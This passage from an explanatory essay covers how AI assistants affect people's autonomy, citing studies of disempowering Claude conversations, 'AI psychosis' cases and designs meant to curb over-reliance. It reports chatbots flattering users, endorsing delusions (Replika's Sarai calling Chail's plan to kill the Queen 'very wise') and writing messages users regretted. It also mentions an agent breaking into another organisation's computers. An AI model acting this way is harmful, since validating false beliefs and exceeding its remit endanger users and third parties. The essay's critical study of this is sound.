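A shared assistant can also make different people more alike. In a 2025 study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food and festivals. AI suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. An Indian participant who typed "S", meaning to name the actor Shah Rukh Khan, might be offered "Scarlett Johansson". That suggestion is easy to ignore, but one about how to describe a festival is harder to recognise as somebody else's.

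Help from AI may benefit each person while making people more alike as a group. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), readers thought short stories were better when the writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but those stories also resembled each other more. An editor reading a hundred submissions has more reason to care about this than any one writer does.

People can express different opinions in the same standard phrases, so similar writing doesn't prove similar thinking. But people whose opinions converge become worse at correcting each other. Suppose five experts review Ruth's flood plan, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular fault. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If they all rely entirely on the same assistant, and it has a 20 per cent chance of missing the fault, the chance is 1 in 5. In the model, c would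 then be close to zero, even though Ruth was still talking to colleagues.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often assistants mislead people in ordinary life. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less in line with her values. For example, a woman might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting jobs before wildlife, or draft a public comment that she sends even though it misstates her position.

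A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They used Claude to rate that potential as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret.

| Potential harm | Example of the severe level | Conversations rated severe | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
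| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. In cases of false belief, the assistant had usually endorsed what the user already suspected, and had rarely invented something outright. Some people sent romantic messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

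Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations overall. They also rated conversations highly when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but gave low ratings when they had acted against their values or judgement. People can regret sending a message once they see the reply, but a false belief feels to them like any other belief. The researchers also tested a model that scores answers during training. Selecting the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were, so that training signal didn't correct the problem.

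The rates are rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95 per cent of the time, but one level can separate moderate from severe. Because severe cases are rare, even small errors can distort their rate. If Claude wrongly rated 0.05 per cent of harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief would be false alarms. The figures for actual harm, however, could be too low, because people who come to harm may never tell the assistant.

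The rates are also per conversation, so they don't measure how many people are affected. If every conversation carried the same 0.076 per cent risk, someone who had 500 a year would have almost a one in three chance of at least one severe case, but the cases are probably concentrated among fewer people. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model, the users or their willingness to confide had changed.

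### "AI psychosis"

In the most alarming cases, people lose touch with reality while talking to a chatbot. Newspapers call this "AI psychosis", which isn't a medical diagnosis. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from Star Wars. He had told his plan to Sarai, his chatbot companion on the app Replika, and Sarai called it "very wise". Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false reality after discussing with ChatGPT whether the world is a simulation.

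Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that such delusions can be distributed across the person and the chatbot. She builds on the idea that tools can be part of how people think, and describes two ways this can go wrong. In one, the chatbot introduces the error. She imagines an Otto who uses a chatbot as his memory. It lists a nonexistent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" among his favourite places, and he now seems to remember it.

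Or the person might supply the false belief and the chatbot develop it, as Sarai did with Chail's. A diary could have stored Chail's plan, but Sarai also answered him, praised him and said it still loved him. People often check what is real by asking others, for example whether they can hear a ringing noise too. A chatbot seems to offer the same check, but it mostly has to rely on what the user tells it. Osler describes asking Claude how to retrieve an inheritance that her mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, and Claude accepts the story and gives advice. Better fact-checking wouldn't fully solve this, because databases don't record private family matters like this one.

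She adds that people with delusions often don't act on them, and speculates that Sarai's approval helped turn Chail's belief into action. Someone who rejects the extended mind thesis can accept nearly all of this. Still, the distributed view draws attention to the whole exchange, even when each reply may look harmless by itself.

Dohnány and colleagues (2025) call their account a "technological folie à deux", after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. They focus more on how the belief grows. Chatbots tend to agree with users and adapt to what they have said, while some people with mental illness have trouble testing their beliefs against reality and have few others to talk to. Each side then reinforces the other. In the simple model, the chatbot strengthens the belief, the person moves further towards it, and isolation reduces c. This account is easier to test than Osler's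 because it predicts that a less agreeable chatbot would slow the process.

The clinical evidence is still limited. Pierre and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, including some whose delusions it seemed to reinforce. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the records may omit other cases. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it is unclear from this figure how many were already ill.

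Cases like these can't establish how often chatbots cause psychosis. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. Among 800 million users, that would be about 200,000 people a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot while becoming ill. Someone who is becoming ill may also sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot, so heavy use could be an early symptom. These explanations are hard to separate in Chail's case. According to prosecutors, he had applied for military and police jobs to get near the royal family before he started using Replika.

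The cases do show that chatbots have encouraged dangerous beliefs, which is reason enough to stop them from doing so. A friend who told Chail that his plan was wise would have acted badly even if Chail would have gone to Windsor anyway.

### Influence and ordinary learning

People also change their minds because of teachers, friends and books, and usually they are better off for it. If the assistant persuades Ruth that she has been using the wrong statistical test, it has influenced her without damaging her autonomy. She knows what changed her mind, she can check the reasons in a textbook, and looking back, she would be glad of the correction.

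Influence is more worrying when the person couldn't have noticed it. Most people in the writing experiments didn't notice it, and the failed warnings suggest that people can know an assistant is biased and still miss the bias in a particular sentence. But unnoticed influence isn't always harmful. Children pick up an accent from their friends without noticing, and few object when they find out.

It also matters whether she would endorse the change on reflection, knowing how it came about. But this test can fail, because the assistant may have changed the standards she judges by. A person who comes to believe in a conspiracy through talking to a chatbot will probably thank it, as the high ratings for such conversations suggest. So it helps to ask what she would have thought of the change beforehand, and whether she still endorses it after some time away from the assistant.

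Time away is most useful if she has other sources. She can then compare the assistant's claims with a sceptical colleague's view and with raw measurements, which even a thoughtful person can't do if she talks only to the assistant. This is the easiest of the three tests for an outsider to apply, because it doesn't require judging which beliefs are authentic.

Outsiders can misjudge people too. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that when someone attached to an AI denies being confused, institutions often take her denial as further evidence of confusion. They add that institutions tend to treat people with histories of betrayal as easily misled, though these people are often unusually wary of attachment. They are right that heavy use or affection doesn't prove that someone has lost her judgement. But her own account can't settle the matter either if most people fail to notice that kind of influence.

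Changes in what people want are harder to assess than changes in belief, because there may be no measurement to check them against. Suppose Ruth's assistant learns that she accepts suggestions for computer modelling more often than for fieldwork, so it offers more modelling, and she gets better at it and enjoys it more. Two years later she calls herself a modeller and hasn't done any fieldwork since spring. A department full of modellers could have changed her in the same way, and she may be happier. But she would have known that her colleagues were modellers, and she could have asked someone in another department what she was missing. With the assistant, she may think she just discovered what she liked. She could test this by spending a month on fieldwork and seeing whether she wants to return to modelling.

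## Which designs keep a person capable and in charge?

Ruth can test whether she still likes fieldwork by spending a month on it, but she is busy and would have to think of it herself. Designers have tried to build such checks into the assistant, so that using it gives her practice or makes her question what it produces. Other proposals would make it easier for her to manage without the assistant.

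### Asking for an answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think when making a decision. Medicine used them before AI, in the form of checklists and requirements that doctors rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. With AI, they are meant to reduce over-reliance, in which people accept a wrong suggestion when they would have done better alone.

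In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer before they saw the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

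| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the 19-point gain on those questions should have raised the overall share of correct answers by nearly 5 points. It rose by only 1 point, so people probably also rejected some good suggestions, as the insurance clerk did.

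The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Answering first guarantees some practice, but Buçinca and colleagues didn't test whether participants' skills improved.

People found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Those who trusted the AI more, or were keener to keep using it, tended to do worse when it was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing on the full task, which included choosing the replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent. Everyone else's share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, a rise that could be chance. Forcing also made both groups much better at spotting the ingredient to remove.

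Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that forcing can make people rely more on automation, and mentions doctors who tire of constant alerts.

Explanations don't reliably help either. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Designers might therefore help more by making answers easy to check. If Ruth's assistant says that a river's floods are getting larger, showing her the five biggest readings in each decade would help her more than a page of reasoning.

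### Hints, study modes and feedback

ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode guide students with questions instead of just giving them answers. They address the risk that a beginner never learns the skill. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school experiment supports this approach, but it also had teachers' notes, so its results may not carry over to a general product.

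A student at home can also turn a study mode off. When OpenAI launched Study Mode in July 2025, users could do so in the middle of a conversation. If a pupil switches it off for six of her ten hardest problems, it protects her practice on only four, however good its hints are. A trial of these modes should therefore count how often students switch them off, which the companies can already do from their records. It should also test everyone who started, including those who stopped using the mode.

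Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, add that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system. They instead tested an assistant that offers guidance by default and gives the full answer only if asked. In their experiment, 704 people in the UK practised ten fraction problems, most of them with this assistant, and then took a six-question test without help.

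Some of them also got feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what they might notice about their own understanding next time. The feedback never said how much help to ask for. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

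| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct in the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

People who got feedback, with or without the points, asked for the answer on about one problem in nine and scored about 66 per cent in the test. Those who had the assistant without feedback asked for it on about one in six and scored 60 per cent. The improvement in test scores is only just statistically significant, and the effect of feedback on the odds of a correct answer is likely to lie between a 2 per cent fall and a 133 per cent rise.

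Nearly 40 per cent of people asked for an answer at least once, whether or not they got feedback. But once someone had asked, the chance of their asking again on the next problem was 56 per cent with feedback and 70 per cent without. People who got feedback were no better at predicting their own scores, so feedback seems to have interrupted a habit without improving their self-knowledge.

The points had no significant effect on requests for answers or on test scores. They made people use the assistant less overall, and those people may have missed some useful explanations. The points weren't worth any money, so a reward that people cared about might work differently.

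The group with only AI scored just slightly below the group without AI, and the gap could easily be chance. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer was enough to deter many people. If so, a company could prevent some of the harm just by withholding the solution until the user asks for it. But the test came straight after practice, and people might start to ignore the feedback after a month, just as Pail's users stopped reading its questions.

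### Questions about the AI's work

People who already have the skill may need help to judge what an AI gives them. In *Tools for Thought*, a research workshop proposal, Tankelevitch, Glassman and colleagues (2025) want AI to make people think more critically as well as work faster. They mention systems that act as "provocateurs" or "coaches", and others that show the same information at different levels of detail. USC Annenberg's *AI as 'Tool for thought'* gives the example of a person working on an essay about Thomas Jefferson. The AI could suggest other views of his life, or ask what motivated earlier writers to describe him as they did, instead of writing the essay.

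Neither of these describes any tests, but Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two kinds of question on 214 people. Participants reviewed five AI-generated plans for writing tasks, along with the resulting drafts. Three of the five contained deliberate errors. Before deciding whether to accept the work, some people had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Others had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group got no questions.

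People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who got the what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the questions about assumptions were the most effective at reducing over-reliance.

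The results in their paper also contradict each other. In the raw results, people who looked for assumptions judged the work most accurately. But in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, they had less than half the control group's odds of judging it accurately. The model also reverses the raw results for the order of all four groups and for whether faulty drafts are harder to judge than sound ones. It may therefore be predicting mistakes instead of correct judgements, in which case the questions about assumptions worked well. Until the researchers clear this up, their conclusion is only a reasonable guess.

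The questions didn't measurably add to people's mental load. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, but those who got them accepted the most faulty drafts, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the wrong one.

### Regulating the coupling

The designs so far each change one moment in an exchange. Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems. He has also called for "extended cognitive hygiene", a term that suggests small, regular habits that prevent trouble, such as checking where a claim came from before relying on it.

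Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further. They argue that engineers can't make AI safe just by constraining it from outside, because it already affects what its users notice and which options they consider. The thing to make safe is the person and the AI together, and their term for how to do so is cognitive co-regulation. Each side does what the other can't, and each limits the other:

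1. The person sets the goals, interprets the context and makes the value judgements. The AI finds patterns, combines information and explores what would happen under other conditions.
2. The AI shows where its claims come from and how uncertain they are.
3. It lets the person compare several sources. A search engine does this by listing them, whereas a chatbot often merges them into one answer.
4. It prompts her to check when the stakes are high.

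For example, if Ruth's assistant forecast a serious flood, it would show which gauges it had used, give a range of water levels and display an older method's forecast next to its own. It would also ask her to look at the raw readings before she warned a village, but it wouldn't interrupt her over minor choices such as the colour of a chart.

Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has "not been directly validated". They propose to measure coupling by how much information a person's decisions share with the AI's over time, or by how far the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. Neither measure can show whether the coupling is healthy. If Ruth and the assistant both read a gauge correctly, they will agree every time, even if neither has influenced the other. A better test would hide the assistant's suggestion in a random half of cases and compare her accuracy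 in the two halves.

Their practical advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the AI being part of anyone's self. Visible sources would help Ruth just as much if the assistant were only a tool. Co-regulation also can't replace outside control, because an agent that breaks into another organisation's computers harms people who have no part in the exchange, and its user may not know what it has done.

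### Keeping exit possible

If Ruth can't leave, she has little power to object when the company changes the assistant. One question about autonomy is whether people should have a say in how the outside parts of their minds are designed, and in whether those parts carry adverts. Owning the tool is one way to get that say. Ruth could download an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the files, and run it on her own computer. Nobody could then retire it or quietly change how it answers. But it would probably be weaker than the best commercial models, and she would have to maintain it herself, as people do with soloware.

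A cheaper option is for Ruth to use the company's model but keep the memory herself. The assistant would write its notes about her projects as plain text files in her own folder, where any other assistant could read them. If she switched, she would still have to get used to a new model. She can confirm a company's claim that its memories are portable only by giving the files to a different assistant and asking it to continue her work.

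She also needs a record of who decided what. Programmers use version control, which stores every change to a program with its date and author. Ruth's record could add who suggested each change, who accepted it and why. When a forecast failed, she could trace the failure to the decision to discard high readings. Keeping this record takes time, and an employer or a court might read it, so she might record decisions about data and leave out her half-formed ideas.

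None of this helps if she has forgotten how to do the work. Aviation has faced this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. In 2014, Casner and colleagues reported that 16 airline pilots tested in a simulator had rusty but mostly intact hand-flying skills. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that went with flying by hand, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

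If other work is similar, people should practise judgement more than routine operations. Ruth would gain little by drawing charts by hand, but a lot by working out from raw readings whether a sensor is faulty.

She also loses less time than she spends practising without the assistant, as long as she practises on real work. If the assistant makes a task 25 per cent faster, then in four hours without it she does what would have taken her 3.2 hours with it, so she loses 48 minutes.

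### How Ruth could arrange her work

Ruth could combine these remedies by sorting her tasks according to what she would lose if she stopped doing them.

| Work | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting charts and converting files | The assistant does it | Mistakes are usually easy to spot, and little else depends on the skill |
| Choosing statistical tests, searching for papers and changing the plotting program | Shared, but she writes down her own answer or plan first | She gets some practice and has something to compare with the assistant's version |
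| Analysing one river's raw data each month | Unaided | She needs this skill to notice when the software is wrong |
| Writing the first version of a research question, and deciding how certain a conclusion should sound | Unaided, with the assistant's comments afterwards | These are the judgements it could most easily change without her noticing |

The student in her group, by contrast, should read charts of a river's flow himself until he has learned how, with hints when he gets stuck.

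Once a month, Ruth checks whether the arrangement is working:

1. She interprets 20 charts without help and compares her score with earlier months. A colleague picks the charts, because she might choose easy ones.
2. She tests the forecaster on the raw flood records she has set aside.
3. She turns the assistant off for a morning, runs her plotting program and looks up why she excluded the gauge in March.
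4. She looks at ten cases in which she and the assistant first disagreed, and finds out who was right. This tells her whether she corrects more answers than she spoils.
5. She looks at how she has been using the assistant. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes over-reliant users as turning to the AI whenever they met a problem, while others read its response first and then worked alone.

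Ruth shouldn't worry about one bad score, because someone who reads 90 per cent of such charts correctly will still get 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13 per cent of the time. Two such months in a row would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. She could decide in advance that if this happens, she will read every chart unaided for the following month. Without such a rule, she may notice that she is getting worse but carry on as before because a deadline is close.

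Nobody has tested this arrangement. It would take perhaps a day a month, which is reasonable for someone whose mistakes could leave a village unprepared for a flood, but too much for someone who uses an assistant to plan dinners.

### Who would choose the harder design?

Most people prefer the design that takes the least effort. People preferred flattering chatbots to ones that disagreed with them, and they thought the less effective questions about AI plans were more helpful. A company that requires more effort from its customers therefore risks losing them to one that doesn't, even if they would become more capable by staying. Customers would notice the extra effort immediately, but those who switched might not discover for years that they had lost skill.

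Making the harder design optional solves only part of the problem. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who were less confident or enjoyed thinking less were more likely to ask for full answers, and they may also be the least likely to turn on a study mode. The feedback didn't work noticeably worse for them, which is a reason to turn it on by default and let people turn it off.

But it can be disrespectful to make an adult work for an answer. If Ruth has decided she doesn't care about formatting charts, an assistant that quizzes her about axis labels overrides her judgement about her own life. Autonomy includes the freedom to give up a skill. A company that decides which skills its users ought to keep also gains a new kind of influence over them, and it may not choose well.

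Ruth can avoid much of this conflict by setting the rules herself in advance. On a quiet Sunday, she might tell the assistant to ask for her own answer before it recommends a statistical test. She will find this annoying on Thursday afternoon, but she chose it. The assistant should still let her break the rule, perhaps after a short delay and with a note in her record, because she will sometimes have a good reason.

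The objection to paternalism is weaker when other people bear the risk. Patients never agreed to their doctor's loss of skill, but they may be harmed by it if the doctor misses a growth on a day the AI is off. A hospital that requires its doctors to practise unaided protects patients, much as an airline protects passengers by requiring the same of its pilots. Hospitals also have a financial reason to pay for this practice if they are liable for mistakes. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no employer to pay for practice, and often nobody else would be harmed if she lost the skill, so she should usually be the one to decide whether to practise.
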